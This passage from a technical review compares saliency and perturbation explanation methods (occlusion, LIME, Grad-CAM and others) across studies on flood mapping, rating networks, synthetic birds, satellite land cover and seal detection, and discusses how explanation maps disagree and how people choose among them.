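In July 2026, Schlegel and Hänsch published a study that varied both the regions and what replaced them. They used a network called a U-Net to label each pixel of a satellite radar image as water or background, rather than to label the image as a whole. They trained and tested it on about 450 images of 512 × 512 pixels from 11 floods.

There is no single class score, so they defined a region's value as the average fall in water probability when that region is removed, taken over all the pixels outside it that the network had marked as water. A positive value means the region helps the network recognise water elsewhere, while a negative value means removing the region makes the network more confident of water elsewhere.

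They removed squares 8, 32 or 128 pixels wide, with and without overlap, and SLIC superpixels of similar sizes. Without overlap, the three widths give 4,096, 256 and 16 altered images. Smaller squares had smaller values, because removing less of the image changes the prediction less. The largest squares often covered both a river and its banks, so it was impossible to tell from their values which of the two mattered. Superpixels followed the shorelines more closely and mixed water and land less.

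Schlegel and Hänsch reached these conclusions by looking at the maps. They measured agreement and faithfulness only for 32-pixel squares, so their measurements do not show which size or shape gives the most faithful maps.

For those measurements they compared five replacements:

- The lowest value in the image produced mostly positive maps, with higher values for background than for water. Water reflects little radar back to the satellite, so this filling makes land look like water.
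- The average background value, a random value typical of the surroundings, and a patch from another image gave similar maps. Most pixels in the collection are background, so all three usually replace a region with something like background.
- Shuffling the pixels within a square keeps their brightness but destroys their arrangement. It gave the highest values to the edges of the water.

To measure agreement, they plotted the values against distance from the water's edge. They also sorted the images into five groups, partly by the amount of water in each image. When the average background value was used as the replacement, water had positive values in two groups and negative values in the other three. Some of this contrast comes from the sorting, which also used the values of water and background in maps made with that replacement.

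To test faithfulness, they removed regions from 44 images in order of importance. Filling the removed regions with noise made the network predict water everywhere, so they instead gave water pixels the average background value and background pixels the average water value. They tracked the Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and actual water and is 1 for a perfect match.

With maps based on the lowest value, the score stayed near 0.8 for a long time, and in four of the groups it fell sharply only after Schlegel and Hänsch had removed between 60% and 95% of the regions. With the three background-like replacements, the score dropped to about 0.3 within the first 10% of removals in images with only tiny spots of water, but it declined slowly in three other groups. Maps based on shuffling did well where the water was scarce or fragmented and poorly where it covered large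 areas. Schlegel and Hänsch suspect that some of this success is a coincidence, because shuffling a square that contains a narrow river mixes water with land.

No replacement did best in every group. The study concludes that maps that rank water above background better reflect the network's behaviour. But the test is biased towards such maps, because its formula appears to count the removed pixels, which the maps' own values exclude, and turning water pixels into background directly lowers the Dice score. A map that ranks water first would therefore do well even if the network did not need that water to recognise the rest of the flood.

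## Which methods do better on the same images, in tests and with people?

All the flood maps came from occlusion, with different regions and replacements. Maps from gradient and activation methods also differ from occlusion maps in their units and level of detail. To compare these families of methods, we first need a way to measure how much two maps disagree.

### Six measures of disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, based their measures of disagreement on interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they often saw the methods disagree. All but one thought it made no sense to compare the values directly, since LIME returns regression coefficients and SHAP returns shares of a score. They instead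 compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign.

Suppose one map of a dog photograph ranks the head first, the body second and the grass third, with the grass counting against the class. A second map ranks the head first, the grass second and the body third, with all three counting in favour of the class. The table shows how the six measures score this pair and what Krishna and colleagues found when they compared LIME with KernelSHAP on photographs.

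| Measure | What it counts | Example | LIME and KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | top features that are on both lists | 1 | 0.95 |
| Rank agreement | those that also have the same position | 1/3 | 0.85 |
| Sign agreement | those that also have the same sign | 2/3 | 0.92 |
| Signed rank agreement | those with the same position and sign | 1/3 | 0.82 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of features in the same order | 2/3 | 0.93 |
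| Rank correlation | similarity of the two orders as a whole | 0.5 | 0.90 |

The last column gives results for ResNet-18 on 1,449 PASCAL VOC photographs. Each method used 100 altered images, and annotators' outlines of objects defined the regions. The description of the experiment does not specify what replaced the removed regions.

Outlines like these divide a picture into only a few regions, which probably explains much of the agreement. A photograph with a dog, a chair and a background has three regions and eight combinations, so 100 altered images cover nearly all of them. Agreement by chance is also high, because two random orders of three regions agree on average on a third of the positions and half of the pairs, and any two lists of the top three contain the same regions. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well the methods agree on maps with 50 or 100 superpixels.

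Krishna and colleagues compared how gradient methods rank individual pixels. The rank correlation between Integrated Gradients (400 steps) and SmoothGrad (200 noisy copies) was 0.001, which means almost no agreement. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement depends on whether the features are regions or pixels. Another reason is that SmoothGrad reports a slope, whereas Integrated Gradients multiplies a slope by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. If the baseline is an average colour, this difference is negative for darker pixels, which reverses the sign of many values and scrambles the ranking.

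The results on tabular data support this second reason. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. Han and colleagues found the same two clusters in their own experiments.

Krishna and colleagues did not compare perturbation maps with gradient maps on photographs, because perturbation maps rank regions and gradient maps rank pixels. They did compare the methods on news articles, where every method ranks words. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the 11 top-ranked words had the same position on both lists. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's was 0.2 to 0.4, although both used 500 altered texts. On images, the two kinds of map can be compared by adding up the gradient map's pixel values in each superpixel, as Garreau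 and Mardaoui did for LIME and Integrated Gradients.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model in a way that controls how much explanation methods disagree. Users would get more consistent maps, but the maps would explain a different model from the one ordinary training would produce. Training could also increase agreement by making the network more nearly linear, since many methods give the same explanation on linear classifiers. Such agreement makes a model easier to explain, but it does not show which method was right about the ordinarily trained model.

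### Six networks with the same task

Maps can also differ because the networks differ. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, compared six networks that output a single rating of how real a computer-generated picture looks to people, rather than a class score. They used 1,367 pictures that 25 people had rated. They kept each network's pretrained layers unchanged and added a small network on top, which they trained ten times with different starting weights and training pictures.

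They made maps with three methods:

- Grad-CAM worked from the last convolutional layer.
- LIME used up to 150 SLIC superpixels and 1,200 altered images. Each altered image kept about 70% of the superpixels and filled the rest with the picture's average colour.
- A masking method centred squares of 3, 17 and 65 pixels on every pixel in turn, set them to zero and averaged the three drops in the predicted rating. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels needs 150,528 altered images for one such map.

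The masking method took about two hours per picture to run on all 60 trained models, so Re Depaolini and Hasson left it out of the comparison between repeated trainings. The table gives correlations for how well each network predicted the ratings and how similar its maps were across the ten trainings.

| Network | Predicted and human ratings | Grad-CAM maps | LIME maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
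| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Grad-CAM looks more stable than LIME on most of these networks, but the experiment's design favours Grad-CAM. The pretrained layers never changed, so Grad-CAM combined almost the same feature maps each time, and only their weights varied. Its maps are also enlarged from a coarse grid, which makes them smooth. LIME's maps contain sampling noise as well as any real difference between the trainings, and its surrogates reproduced only about 44% to 60% of the variation in the predictions. Using more altered images would probably raise LIME's figures.

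Re Depaolini and Hasson found only weak, non-significant correlations within each network between the stability of a picture's maps and the size of the prediction error.

Agreement between different networks was much lower. Average correlations were low to moderate for Grad-CAM and near zero for the masking method, except between the two VGG networks, whose masking maps correlated at 0.35. LIME's correlations were also low, and again highest for the VGG pair. Correlations varied widely between pictures, and for some pictures even the masking maps of different networks correlated above 0.5.

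This ranking may depend on the methods' settings. Two smooth maps tend to correlate more than two speckled ones, and a third of the masking map comes from squares only 3 pixels wide. Re Depaolini and Hasson mention the lack of smoothing as a possible cause. Using only the 65-pixel squares, or blurring all the maps to the same degree before comparing them, would show how much of Grad-CAM's lead is due to its resolution.

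We would also expect faithful maps to differ between networks. People's ratings of how real a picture looks correlated at 0.84 with their ratings of its technical quality, so a network can predict realness ratings by detecting quality. When Re Depaolini and Hasson controlled for quality, the VGG networks' predictions barely correlated with the realness ratings (0.01 and 0.03), while the other four networks' predictions still correlated at 0.15 to 0.24. A VGG network and a Barlow Twins network can therefore give similar ratings for different reasons, and a map that hid this would be misleading.

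The low agreement is a bigger problem for psychologists who want to use a network's map to find out what people look at. Several networks predict people's judgements about equally well, but their maps highlight different parts of the picture, so psychologists cannot tell from the predictions alone which network resembles human vision.

Part of the study compares LIME with masking on the same predictor, the average of all 60 models. Averaging raised the correlation with the human ratings to 0.73. For this combined model, LIME's maps correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6 with the masking maps, although LIME's surrogates reproduced 60% to 70% of the variation in the model's predictions. Both methods perturb the image, so the differences must come from which regions they perturb, what they replace them with, how they sample the perturbations and which formula they use.

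### Birds with removable parts

Neither study can show which of two conflicting maps is right, because nobody knows what evidence the networks use. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, address this with computer-generated pictures of invented birds. Each bird has a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail, and each part comes in several versions. They drew 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations at random to serve as species. Background objects, lighting and viewpoint vary from picture to picture. A human expert identified 97.4% of the 500 test birds correctly.

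The software can draw the same bird without its beak, so the test needs no grey patch or inpainting. The 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts, and the network learns to spread its prediction for these equally over all species that have the remaining parts. A fall in the score therefore reflects lost evidence rather than a strange-looking image.

Hesse and colleagues applied several tests to 24 combinations of network and explanation method. One test adds up a map's values within each body part and correlates the totals with the fall in the score when that part is removed. Others check whether the parts marked as important are enough for the prediction, whether the prediction changes without them, and whether maps for two species highlight the parts specific to each.

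Another test uses the known combination of five parts that defines each species. A network can often identify a bird without seeing all five. There are 9 kinds of tail and 6 kinds of wings, so the tail and wings alone would identify about two in five of 50 randomly chosen species. Hesse and colleagues therefore accept any set of parts that is enough to identify the species. If the tail and wings form the smallest such set, a map that highlights only the tail scores 1/2. A map that highlights all five parts gets a full score, so a separate test penalises highlighting irrelevant parts.

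A map that highlights the whole picture would look right if the classifier responded to everything in it, so Hesse and colleagues also report the share of background objects whose removal lowers the score by less than 5%.

These tests avoid the usual problems with replacements, but their results still depend on the choice of neighbourhood. The test that correlates a map with the effect of missing parts removes one part at a time, so occlusion would get a perfect result by definition if its regions matched the parts exactly and it removed them as cleanly. Shapley values could do worse without being wrong. If a network recognises a species equally well from the tail or the beak, removing either alone changes nothing, so the test's reference value for both is 0, whereas Shapley values divide the credit between them. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a simplified model that handles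 each part separately.

A perturbation method's result also depends on its settings. If LIME fills superpixels with grey, the network receives images unlike the clean removals in its training data. A beak may share a superpixel with part of the head, so the map cannot separate them. LIME also gives every pixel in a superpixel the same value, so when pixel values are added up, a part's total depends on its area. If a beak of 100 pixels and a wing of 1,000 pixels both have a coefficient of 0.2, their totals are 20 and 200. Dividing each total by the area would remove this difference, but it would also change the results for gradient methods. Hesse and colleagues note that there may be no single correct way to turn a map into values for parts.

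### Land seen from above

Satellite images are a hard case for perturbation, because one type of land can fill most of the picture. Klotz and colleagues compared five methods on three collections:

| Collection | Image size | Colour bands | Land classes | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigEarthNet | 120 × 120 | 10 | 19 | ResNet-50 |
| DeepGlobe | 120 × 120 | 3 | 6 | ResNet-18 |
| Five Billion Pixels | 256 × 256 | 4 | 24 | ResNet-18 |

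Occlusion moved a window of 50 × 50 pixels in steps of 10 and set the covered pixels to zero. This gives 64 positions in the smaller images, where the window covers about a sixth of the picture. It covers only 4% of the larger images. LIME used 15 SLIC superpixels and a Euclidean kernel with a width of 500. Two vectors of 15 ones and zeros are at most 3.9 apart, so if LIME measured distance between such vectors, all the altered images had practically the same weight. Klotz and colleagues do not state how many altered images LIME used or what filled the removed superpixels.

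The measures themselves were checked first. A reliable measure's score should barely change under slight noise in the image or the network, but it should change under noise strong enough to alter the predicted class. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, the most reliable measure was the local Lipschitz estimate, which records the largest change in a map under slight noise, at 0.79. The two randomisation measures scored 0.68 and 0.60, the two faithfulness measures 0.60 and 0.56, and the two localisation measures 0.52 and 0.51.

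Faithfulness scores depend on how the test removes pixels. Klotz and colleagues ran one deletion test on BigEarthNet in four ways. Its reliability was 0.61 when it replaced the most important regions first with black, 0.64 when it used the average value instead, and 0.75 when it used the average value and started with the least important regions. They therefore recommend this last version for images of this kind.

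The next table averages the main results over the three collections. The first column of scores measures the correlation between a map's values and the fall in the network's score when pixels are removed. The second comes from a deletion test with superpixels. Stability is the local Lipschitz estimate, and the randomisation score measures how much more complex a map becomes when the network's weights are random. Higher is better in all four. The times are for DeepGlobe.

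| Method | Correlation | Deletion | Stability | Randomisation | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 2.04 |
| LIME | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 28.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.69 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| LRP | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Random map | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

Klotz and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM as a general starting point because it is fast and had the highest average across all measures. Its advantage does not come mainly from faithfulness, since occlusion had the best correlation score and the five methods were within 0.03 of each other on the deletion test. Anyone who cares most about the effect of removing land from the image has little reason to prefer Grad-CAM, apart from its speed.

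The stability scores also need careful interpretation. A random map scored 0.61 and LIME 0.34, even though Klotz and colleagues found this measure the most reliable. LIME draws new altered images each time it runs, and noise in the picture can move the borders of its superpixels. Keeping the altered images and superpixels the same would probably make LIME's maps more stable without making them more faithful. Klotz and colleagues stress that their check shows how consistently a measure behaves, and that a consistent measure can still be invalid.

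Occlusion might have done better with other settings. Klotz and colleagues recommend filling covered pixels with the average value in the tests, but they used zero for occlusion, even though they point out that some satellite bands rarely contain zeros. Window size matters too. When farmland fills the picture, covering a sixth of it leaves plenty of farmland in view, so the score may not fall, as in the four-region example.

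In one image cited by Klotz and colleagues, Grad-CAM located only one of five aeroplanes, which they attribute to its averaging of derivatives over the whole picture. Relevance propagation spreads a fixed total over each class, so in one image a large field got much lower values per pixel than a small town, although the network was about equally confident of both.

### What people do with conflicting maps

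When explanations disagree, users often choose one by reputation. Krishna and colleagues showed five pairs of explanations to each of 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, and asked which explanation in each pair they would rely on. The explanations were for a neural network that predicts a criminal defendant's risk score from seven features, not for an image classifier. In 68% of the answers, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

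Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, but chose gradient times input in only 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. In a further 23%, they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. The task didn't show them which explanation was more faithful, so their choices measure reputation and plausibility.

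Of the 19 participants who answered a question about their daily work, 14 said they encounter such disagreements. Of those 14, seven relied on their own rules, such as preferring methods that are easy to implement. Five had no way to decide, and only two mentioned measuring faithfulness.

A stricter test is whether a map changes how well people do a task. Re Depaolini and Hasson cite a 2023 study by Boyd and colleagues in which activation maps from an AI system did not change people's decisions about whether images were real or fake. By contrast, in Ribeiro and colleagues' study, fewer students trusted the wolf classifier after seeing LIME's maps of it.

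The two results do not show that perturbation maps help people more than activation maps. Boyd and colleagues' participants judged the images, while the students judged a classifier with a crude, deliberate flaw and had no comparison group. The higher ratings for GLIME's maps and for segments that follow objects do not show this either, since they mostly reflect what people liked or found convincing. Researchers could compare the methods directly by giving separate groups the same predictions with no map, a perturbation map or a gradient map, and counting how many of the classifier's errors each group noticed.

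Maps may also do harm. Krishna and colleagues cite broader research in which data scientists misunderstood explanation tools and could not use them effectively to find faults. In another study, people were worse at noticing a model's mistakes when the model was supposed to be easy to interpret.

### Counting seals

In *On Thin Ice*, Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025) used several explanation methods together on a network they had trained to find harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. The network is a detector rather than a classifier, so it draws a box around each seal and gives the box a confidence score. Conservation staff need to know whether it recognises the seals or relies on the ice around them.

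Zhou and colleagues made maps with LIME and two versions of Grad-CAM that do not average the derivatives, HiResCAM and LayerCAM. They compared the maps with the annotators' boxes in 76 test images containing 132 seals.

| Method | Share of strongly marked pixels inside the boxes | Boxes that the highest point hit |
|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 67.7% | 94.7% |
| HiResCAM | 58.6% | 69.7% |
| LIME | 48.8% | 92.4% |

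LIME's figures are not a fair test of the method. Zhou and colleagues changed its maps to give more weight to superpixels near a detected seal and less to distant ones. If the detector had relied on distant ice, this change would have hidden that reliance. They used SLIC superpixels, but do not state what replaced the hidden superpixels or how many altered images LIME used. LIME's low share in the first column could come from the shape of the superpixels, since one that crosses the edge of a box puts some of its value outside the box.

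Zhou and colleagues also searched for the smallest change that makes the detector miss a seal. At each step, the search altered the superpixel that lowered the confidence most, until the confidence fell below 0.5 or the search had taken 80 steps. Filling the superpixels with a constant background colour removed 97% of the detections, while noise removed 80% and blur only 21%. They conclude that the detector relies on the outlines and structure of the seals' bodies, which blur partly preserves.

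An experiment with black patches complicates this conclusion. Zhou and colleagues report a success rate of 100% and infer that the detector does not rely mainly on colour. But the search succeeded in only 40 of the 76 images, and the rate seems to leave out the other 36. If those count as failures, the rate is 53%, well below the result for the background colour. It may be lower because a seal painted black still looks like a dark shape on pale ice, and this detector tends to mistake dark shapes for seals.

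The search also altered only superpixels that overlapped the seal's box or lay right next to it. It therefore shows that the detector depends on the seal, but not whether it also depends on the surroundings. Covering patches of ice further away, with the same total area, number of superpixels and replacement, would test whether it does.

The most useful finding came from reviewing the false alarms, several of which were patches of black ice. In the example that Zhou and colleagues show, all three methods highlighted the ice, but the detector's own box had already marked that spot, so the maps added little to the diagnosis. The likely cause is that Zhou and colleagues had removed photographs without seals from the training data, including some of bare, dark ice. They propose adding more pictures of black ice to the training set. Counting the retrained detector's false alarms on new photographs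 would test the diagnosis.
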